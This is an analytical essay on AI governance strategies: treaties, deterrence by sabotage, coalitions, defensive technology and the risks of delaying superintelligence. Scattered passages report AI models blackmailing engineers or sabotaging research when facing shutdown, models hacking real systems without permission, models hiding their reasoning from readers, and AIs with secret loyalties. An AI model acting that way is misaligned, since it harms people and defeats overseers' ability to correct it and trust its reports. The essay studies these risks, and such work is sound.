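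That is a good argument against speeding up for the sake of Plan C, but a weaker one against preparing for Plan C, since much of the preparation is useful under Plan A too. For example, Greenblatt and Larsen want companies to use AI to design better ways of verifying agreements and to demonstrate dangers that might persuade governments to act.

They also mention a more drastic option, which they call self-immolation. The leader would stop improving its AI, let others overtake it, put everything into safety research and give away the results. They doubt that any chief executive would allow this, though they think it might turn out, in hindsight, to have been the obviously moral thing to do.

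### Restraining companies by law

A law can force a pause that a company's leaders would never choose, but only if officials know what is happening inside the company and somebody has the authority to stop it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes rules for a country that puts its AGI work into a single project. Staff would have to report on risks regularly and whenever the project passed a compute threshold or found a worrying capability. The project would define in advance which risks require a halt. Both technical staff and leaders could start an emergency pause, and dissenters and whistleblowers would have formal protection. A legislature could impose much the same rules on private companies. Under such a law, OpenBrain's safety team could have stopped Agent-4 on its own authority instead of having to ask a committee.

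States don't need to cooperate on harms that a country's own companies cause within its borders, because national law can address them. If an American hospital uses a model that invents drug doses, Congress can deal with the problem without consulting other countries. Superintelligence is different, because one that escaped from a laboratory in Shenzhen would be as dangerous to Americans as one that escaped in San Francisco.

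A government acting alone can still slow its companies down somewhat. Greenblatt and Larsen discuss an approach they call "China match", in which American companies advance only as fast as China would by default. It is most attractive if American security is poor and China progresses mainly by using leaked models and algorithms, because China then slows down whenever America does, and America loses almost nothing by slowing down. Otherwise, however strict a law Congress passed, China's pace would determine how long America could keep to it without falling behind.

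### If alignment is cheap

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money, time or performance a developer gives up to make an AI aligned. Nobody gains from an AI that ignores its owner, so if the tax were close to zero, a developer in a race would have no reason to skip alignment.

The two-team formula from *Racing to the Precipice* shows how little alignment could slow the leading team if that team is to choose full safety. If the leader is only 0.05 ahead and the follower's enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose full safety only if each point of safety reduces its speed by at most a tenth of a point, instead of a whole one. If the teams are level, neither can choose full safety if doing so slows it down.

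Anthropic published encouraging evidence on this question in May 2026. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that researchers had found in models across the industry. In tests using fictional scenarios, an AI facing shutdown or some other obstacle would sometimes blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training data on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it misbehaved.

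| Training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None of the below | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens in which an AI resists a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar cases in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens in which an AI advises a *person* facing a dilemma | About the same |

The last dataset resembles the tests least, but training on it matched the best result with 28 times less data. The resulting model also did better in a separate automated audit. Training on cases like the tests can improve the test score without much changing how the model behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that explaining why an action is right works better than just demonstrating it. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how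 Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

Other results from that year also suggest that some alignment work needs few resources. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training and found that they could end up with different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for fixes to ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each training run took about half an hour on one chip, and the models kept most of their abilities. The best fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better than fixes from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours.

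Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presented that work to the public on 28 August. Three days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems without permission during security tests over the summer. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and in three of the incidents a badly configured test environment had let the models reach the internet. Anthropic blamed both its own operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

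In December, Lindsey wrote on behalf of another Anthropic team that alignment training often generalises poorly (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This contradicts the May result less than it seems to. Kutasov and colleagues also saw training carry over badly when they used cases close to the test. They found that better-chosen data can make it carry over widely, whereas Lindsey describes what often happens in practice. The May experiments also mostly used small and mid-sized models, and they measured an already known failure. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit loopholes in its training, and they regard the alignment of superintelligence as unsolved. Lindsey's statement therefore deserves more weight for predicting how a new and much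 more capable model will behave.

Checking whether a quick fix has worked may also be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning can miss more. A developer in a hurry could apply a quick fix, see good test scores and sincerely believe it had worked even if it hadn't.

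Specialists read this evidence very differently. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which states MIRI's views, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. If that is right, racing developers have no adequate safety method that they could adopt with few resources. Experiments so far show that developers can fix known failures with few resources, but nobody has yet shown, with any amount of resources, how to find the unknown failures of a system cleverer than the people testing it.

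If alignment were cheap and reliable, states would not need to cooperate to keep AI from escaping its makers' control, because the leader in the race could publish the method. But alignment would not stop an army from using its AI to attack another country. It could even encourage more states to race, as Stafford and colleagues found with better safety technology in general.

### Deterrence by sabotage

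In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states will deter one another with threats. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds. They might start with cyberattacks on its data centres. If those failed, they might bomb the data centres or their power supplies, as Delaney describes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Since every state can foresee this, none has much reason to try.

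MAIM differs from Plan B, in which the United States sabotages others to stay ahead. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage each other, and all of them stay below the dangerous level.

One objection is that a state can't easily tell when to act. In the Cold War, a missile launch was unmistakable. A bid for superintelligence could look like the work of an ordinary data centre until very late, and there is no obvious place to draw a red line. China might consider it intolerable for AI to do most of America's AI research, while the US government thought it had years before anyone would object. The United States would then cross China's red line without knowing it.

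Sabotage may also achieve too little. If a project needs twelve more months of work and a rival's cyberattacks set it back one month every six months, it finishes only two months late. To stop the project from advancing, each attack would have to undo six months of work, which probably means destroying buildings. That would be an act of war against a country that may have nuclear weapons, so the racing state might gamble that its rival wouldn't attack.

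The threat of sabotage also weakens if the racing state buries its data centres or spreads them out. Even ordinary protection against theft makes sabotage harder, which is why Barnett and Scher wanted security that would stop terrorists but not governments.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answered the critics six months after the original paper. It argues that any superpower would act to stop a rival from turning its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. On this view, states will be tempted to sabotage their rivals whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, so rejecting the policy would not remove the danger, but governments can make the situation more stable. The original proposals include making clear in advance how a state would escalate, building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, and allowing inspections.

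This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the alternative to MAIM is a quiet race. But the stabilising measures reintroduce cooperation, as Barnett and Scher suspected was true of their own sabotage scenario. If two states know each other's red lines, stay behind them and let inspectors in, they have tacitly agreed to limit what they build. Deterrence does reduce the need for trust, because a government that expects bombs on its data centre has a reason to let inspectors in even if it despises the country that sends them. MAIM might therefore lead to a treaty, if nobody misjudges a red line first.

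### One coalition sets the terms

Dario Amodei expects a rival to give in to a strong enough coalition. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente strategy" in which democracies pull ahead together. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with every country that supported their coalition. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the contest. Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan is broadly the same, with the United States in charge.

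Amodei and Hendrycks disagree about what China would do as it fell behind. In the entente strategy, China eventually accepts a good offer, whereas under MAIM it attacks the data centres before the offer is made.

A simple example shows how much the losing state must trust the coalition before accepting its terms. Let outright victory be worth 1 to China and defeat 0. Accepting the terms is worth 0.4 if the coalition keeps its promises and 0 if it breaks them. Sabotage has a 60% chance of restoring a balance worth 0.5, but fighting lowers the payoff by 0.1 whatever happens, so sabotage is worth 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2. China should then accept only if it thinks the coalition is more than 50% likely to keep its promises.

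Once the coalition dominated, it could safely break its promise, so a bigger lead makes the promise harder to believe. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American government signs a peace treaty with China while planning to overthrow China's leaders. A real Chinese government would have to consider that possibility. Amodei's condition that rivals move toward democracy makes acceptance even harder, because the leaders deciding whether to accept would lose power.

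If the loser accepted, the winner could enforce safety rules everywhere without a further bargain between equals. Rendall and colleagues objected that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the rival not to attack before then. The rival would probably want credible guarantees in return, which would take negotiation. The coalition would also have to align its own AI while hurrying to get ahead.

### Building the defences first

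Buterin prefers to build defences that work against any attacker. In a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, he called this approach d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defensive, though he also uses it for decentralised and democratic. Developers would speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone the power to dominate others. His examples include better vaccines and air filtration against disease, more secure software, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true.

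A country can build these defences without its rivals' agreement. It can fit air filters in its schools or repair the software that runs its power stations even while its rivals keep racing. This eases the security dilemma, because an air filter, like one of Jervis's fortresses, can't be used to invade and so would not frighten them. A country can even benefit from giving such defences away, since a neighbour with good vaccines is less likely to export an epidemic.

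Time is the main difficulty. In his 2026 reply to Alexander, Buterin describes two views. One expects AI to be a revolution about as big as industrialisation or the internet, and the other holds that a superintelligence that could destroy the world may be less than three years away. Countries have time to replace old software and refit buildings if the first view is right, but most of that work won't be finished if the second is. Some defences, such as AI that finds flaws in software, also help attackers, and software companies often take months to fix known flaws.

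It is also unclear whether any defence would hold against a superintelligence looking for ways round it. In January 2025 Buterin himself suggested that, as well as building defences, the world should be able to switch off 90–99% of its computing power for a year or two as a last resort to gain time. Governments would have to agree to build that switch. Kokotajlo's team likewise treats defence as an addition to a deal, and the countries in *AI 2040* spend a small part of their new wealth on defence.

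### Which dangers one state can reduce alone

The claim that AI safety requires cooperation between states is too broad, because it covers several dangers, and a single government can do more about some of them than others.

| Danger | What one state can do alone | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Test, slow or stop its own developers, and publish cheap safety methods | Stop a foreign developer from losing control of a superintelligence |
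| Misuse | Guard its own models and strengthen software and public health | Recall a dangerous open-weight model from abroad |
| War | Keep people in charge of its own weapons and avoid threatening moves | Guarantee that a rival shows the same restraint |
| Concentrated power | Divide control of AI between companies, courts and elected bodies | Keep another state from using AI to dominate |

Acting alone, a state can do most about misuse and about concentrated power at home. It can protect targets within its borders from criminals who use AI. The obstacle to dividing power is usually domestic, since the people who would have to give it up often write the rules. But rivalry between states can also be an obstacle, because a government that fears losing to China may want one strong national project with few people in charge.

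Acting alone, a state can do least about the risks of war and superintelligence. It can lower the risk of war by showing restraint, but a rival may take that for weakness. Even perfect caution at home leaves it exposed to a superintelligence built by the least careful developer anywhere. Governments could solve this problem without dealing with each other only if aligning a superintelligence took little extra money or effort, and the evidence that it will is poor. The other ways of dealing with a careless foreign developer involve persuading, threatening or defeating it, and each works only if the other side responds as hoped.

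*we need breadth first ai safety plans* interprets Barnett and Scher as favouring an international halt because it depends on the fewest conditions. That is a sensible thing to look for in a plan, but how likely each condition is to be met also matters. A plan with four independent conditions that each have a 60% chance of being met has about a 13% chance of working. A plan with a single condition is more likely to work only if that condition has a better than 13% chance, and many people would put the chance of America and China agreeing to a halt lower than that. The estimate of 5–20% for something like Plan A includes values both above and below 13%.

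Governments can pursue more than one plan, however, and some of what a state can do alone also makes an agreement easier. A country whose software and hospitals could withstand an AI attack would lose less if another state broke a treaty, so it could accept less thorough inspections. Better security at its AI companies would help in the same way, because a rival that cheated on the treaty would have less to steal. Racing for dominance, by contrast, makes a later treaty harder to verify, because it gives the rival a reason to hide chips and prepare sabotage.

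## How can cooperation still end badly?

A treaty between the United States and China could collapse. If it lasted, it could give too much power to the people who enforce it, or hold back cures that would have saved lives. Much of the debate concerns Plan A, the deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, because it is detailed enough for critics to find faults.

### When a deal collapses

A deal with a 5% risk of collapse each year has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. If the yearly risk is 10%, that chance falls to about 35%. Nobody knows the true rate. Nuclear limits between the United States and Russia lasted about three decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, as Astral Codex Ten notes.

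Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that if Plan A collapsed, it would leave the two countries worse off than when they started. The deal holds back software from about 2030 but lets everyone keep building data centres. On his reading of the plan, the world has about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If the deal then broke, countries could use all of it for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. Davidson compares the data centres to dry tinder piled up inside a city with a fire at the gates.

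The danger depends on how much each tenfold increase in compute speeds up the explosion. According to Davidson, the plan's estimate is a factor of about 5. When Lawfare put the criticism to Daniel Kokotajlo, he guessed 3. At a factor of 3, two tenfold increases would multiply the speed by 9, and four by 81. The table shows how long it would take to make progress that would otherwise have taken a year.

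| When the deal breaks | Growth in compute | If each tenfold increase triples the speed | If it multiplies the speed by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About 6 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 4 to 5 days | About 14 hours |

The shortest times are probably too short. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some steps take a fixed time however many chips a developer has. If such steps made up only 5% of a year's work, they alone would take 18 days, which is still very little time for two governments to calm a crisis.

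Unused software would also pile up, and a country that left the deal could immediately use every published method that regulators had banned. By then many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try to build superintelligence, and each would have a reason to go first if it thought a rival could get there within a week.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. For someone who is 99% sure that the present race ends in extinction, a faster race can hardly be worse. Davidson contrasts this person with one who puts the risk at 10% and expects a compute shortage to prevent an intelligence explosion. For the second person, the data centres built under Plan A could create the danger the plan is meant to prevent.

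### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

The proposed answer is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country puts its new data centres where its rival could destroy them. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep working. If the deal broke, both countries would lose all the data centres they had built since signing it, and the extra speed would disappear. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and that an agreed way to destroy them would be less likely to start a world war.

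Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Inspectors might take days to notice cheating, and by then the cheat could have copied its best model to a safe place, disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to guard the buildings. His greatest worry is that the other side wouldn't want to retaliate. China might hold back from destroying American data centres because America would then destroy China's, just as fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. To prevent a quick rebuild, each would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of both economies.

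Retaliation could even help the country that cheated. According to figures Davidson takes from the plan, America has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. But both also keep older chips in storage, out of their rival's reach, and America has ten times as many as China. If China carried out the threat, its compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

China would therefore have to be very afraid of an intelligence explosion to retaliate. Suppose the US cheats, and China can either destroy the data centres or race. Destroying them gives China a payoff of 0.3, while racing gives it 0.5 if the race doesn't end in disaster and 0 if it does. China should then retaliate only if it thinks the risk of disaster is above 40%. Even if the leaders who signed the deal believed that, their successors ten years later might not.

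One fix Davidson suggests is to let AI systems bomb the data centres of any country that breaks the treaty, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat easier to believe, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. A 1% chance of a false alarm each year would mean almost a 10% chance of at least one in a decade.

A government might also use the threat for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. In the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the post's author suggests that China could gain from destroying everyone's chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did.

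Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. But secret projects can steal software more easily than chips, and a smaller AI that relies on new methods may reason in a form people can't read. He isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would limit chips first, because governments could allow more later. They would find it very hard to give up enormously valuable data centres once they had built them. That is a good reason to start with fewer chips while nobody knows whether the threat of destruction would work.

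Plan A also changes who would win a race if the deal collapsed. China would have the same published algorithms as America and much more compute than before the deal. Davidson fears this could lead to a Chinese dictatorship over the world. He doesn't consider this decisive, because he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

### Secret projects get more time

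If a deal pauses legal AI development, a secret project can keep catching up for as long as the pause lasts. *AI 2040* expects catching up to take more than a decade, so the same hidden chips could be harmless in the deal's third year but decisive by its fifteenth.

Hidden AI projects would matter most under a complete halt, when nobody else had advanced AI. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo imagined a world still arguing in 2040 about how to restart AI. In his scenario, a project with 100,000 hidden chips had by then made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and was a few years from automating AI research.

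A cheating project would also become harder to sustain and to hide over time. A reader replied that most AI chips probably break after about five years of use. If a fifth of them failed each year and the project couldn't buy more, its 100,000 chips would fall to about 11,000 in ten years. Its algorithms would have to become 25% more efficient every year to make up for the losses. Spies would also have more time to find it. If the chance of discovery were 15% each year, a project that needed twelve years would have an 86% chance of being caught. At 5% each year, the chance would be about 46%.

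Better algorithms could eventually defeat any inspection. Another participant in the discussion considered a case in which researchers had found a way to run superintelligence on very few chips, and the American and Chinese governments both knew the method. Either government could then build superintelligence in secret, so the deal would last only if both were too afraid of it to do so.

### Power for the people who enforce the deal

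Officials who can monitor every large data centre could use that access to control their own citizens. Séb Krier objects that Plan A would give states the tools for repression, and that its inspections would detect countries that broke the deal but wouldn't prevent governments from abusing it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the American government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to, that the president has emergency powers over AI companies, and that Plan A would let foreign governments and the public see as well.

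That answers the objection better for AI research than for everyday use. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that people would use AI for almost everything, on machines that governments could monitor. Worldwide, the plan would allow only 100,000 H100-equivalents for services that guarantee not to store users' requests, and up to 100 billion for services with no such guarantee. If both limits were reached, about one chip in a million would offer full privacy. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, so this problem should be fairly easy to fix.

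A commenter on the same post argued more generally that every plan to spread power widely has a nearly identical version in which the people in charge keep the power for themselves, and that they will prefer that version. Kokotajlo answered that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them democratic, would be far less dangerous than one dictator. He is right about the difference, but it would shrink if those governments agreed among themselves to ignore their citizens.

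In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian world government could last much longer than past dictatorships, because no free country would be left to compete with it or to show its people a better life. A treaty between rivals falls far short of a world government. But if the treaty also decided which countries could ever have advanced AI, people living under a bad government would have fewer places to look for help.

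The danger could also come from a few people inside one country. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A leader with enough obedient AI might not need them. They also warn about AI with secret loyalties, trained to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone.

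Plan A would make secret loyalties harder to hide, because outsiders could study how companies trained their models. It would do less to stop a president who openly ordered an obedient AI to break the law, since training records don't show what users later ask a model to do. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a court can't oversee a president's AI if it doesn't know what the AI is doing. The plan would make research public but keep ordinary use private, so courts and legislatures would need a separate right to inspect the government's own use of AI.

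### Losing influence without a race

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could also lose control gradually, without a coup or an AI rebellion. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to consider what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, loses less when its citizens are unhappy.

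Ending the race between states wouldn't stop people's share of the economy from shrinking. In *AI 2040*, few Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that people would be a "small sliver" on top of an economy of robots. If people and machines each produced half of everything, and machine output doubled each year while human output stayed the same, the human share would fall to about 3% in five years.

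Competition between companies would probably drive the change even under a treaty. Plan A limits how capable AI can be, but companies would still compete on price. Suppose a delivery company spends $100 to serve each customer and charges $105. Having people check its AI's decisions adds another $10. If its rivals drop those checks and keep charging $105, the company loses $5 on every customer, and it would have to drop the checks too or go out of business. A law requiring every company to keep the checks would remove that pressure within a country. Countries whose companies sold to the same customers would need to agree on the rule.

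People may be able to keep their influence without jobs. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies listen closely to them because they vote. In the scenario, Americans also receive a payment from the wealth that AI creates. According to Astral Codex Ten, it rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. But today's pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, and a government could cut the payment later. It would be safer to give people AI company shares that politicians couldn't easily take away.

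AI could also influence how people vote. Plan A calls for a heavy tax on AI that tries to persuade people, though *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* expresses reservations about this solution. Plan A also hopes that AI forecasters will help voters and politicians make wiser choices. Honest forecasters could strengthen democracy, but people who always follow their advice have given up some control, even if the advice is good.

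Plan A ends with governments giving AI the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power, once the world is very confident that AI is aligned, perhaps around 2040. Elected leaders still make everyday policy. An aligned AI could stop a president from launching a coup. But if that confidence were misplaced, the AIs could deceive governments, as they do in *AI 2027*, and people might have no way to take the power back.

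### The cost of waiting

Even a treaty that works perfectly can lead to deaths by delaying superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will die without large advances in medicine, which superintelligence might bring. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

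A simple calculation illustrates Bostrom's reasoning. Suppose an average person has 40 years left to live, but would live another 1,400 if superintelligence went well and die at once if it went badly. Building it immediately would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of disaster was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. But at a risk of 97%, a person would have a 3% chance of an extremely long life and a 97% chance of dying at once, which few people would choose. Bostrom's more complicated models allow for this by giving less weight to each extra year in a very long life.

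The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Plan A would only delay it, so what matters is how much the delay reduces the risk. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay would mean at most about 600 million deaths that superintelligence could have prevented, or 7.5% of the world's 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. Someone who expects it to cut the risk from 50% to 15% should therefore support it, while someone who expects a cut from 10% to 5% should not.

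Plan A's delay would lead to fewer than 600 million deaths, because people would have AI as good as top human experts for part of that time. Astral Codex Ten predicts that this AI will produce cancer cures by 2035. Under a complete halt, people would miss out on more of these benefits.

For many of the assumptions Bostrom tested, the best strategy was to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Plan A has a similar pause near the end but takes longer to get there. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

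Much of their disagreement may be about whose lives count. In a post presenting *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he left out the view that the main aim should be to minimise the risk of extinction, and says other factors would matter to an overall judgement. If future generations count, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of the 8 billion people alive today, and a much smaller reduction in risk would justify ten years of delay.

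A long delay also leaves the world exposed to dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If these had a 0.2% chance of destroying civilisation each year, the total risk would be about 2% over ten years and 18% over a hundred. Astral Codex Ten concludes that delaying superintelligence could make sense for decades, but not for centuries.

### Harms that a better treaty could reduce

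Some of these harms come from the treaty's own terms, so negotiators can remove them by changing those terms. The others would exist without a treaty, and addressing them also requires national laws or spending.

| Harm | Does cooperation cause it? | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A faster race after a collapse | Yes, if the deal lets compute grow | Limit new chips at first |
| A secret project overtakes everyone | No, but a halt makes it more valuable | Protect whistleblowers and keep inspecting after the first search |
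| Enforcers abuse their access | Yes | Guarantee private AI services and let courts inspect the inspectors |
| A small group seizes power | No | Check AI for secret loyalties and require several people to approve dangerous orders |
| People slowly lose influence | No | Require human checks at all companies and give people a lasting share of AI's wealth |
| Lives lost through delay | Yes | Allow medical AI and set conditions for ending the slowdown |
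| War and pandemics | No, but delay could prolong the danger | Spend more on vaccines and other defences |

Some of these remedies conflict. Limiting chips would make a deal's collapse less dangerous, but would leave fewer AI researchers working on medicines. Private AI services would protect citizens from their governments, but could also hide someone designing a biological weapon. Negotiators who expect a deal to break within ten years should care most about limiting chips. If they expect it to last for fifty, they should worry more about who controls the inspectors and how people without jobs will keep a say in government.
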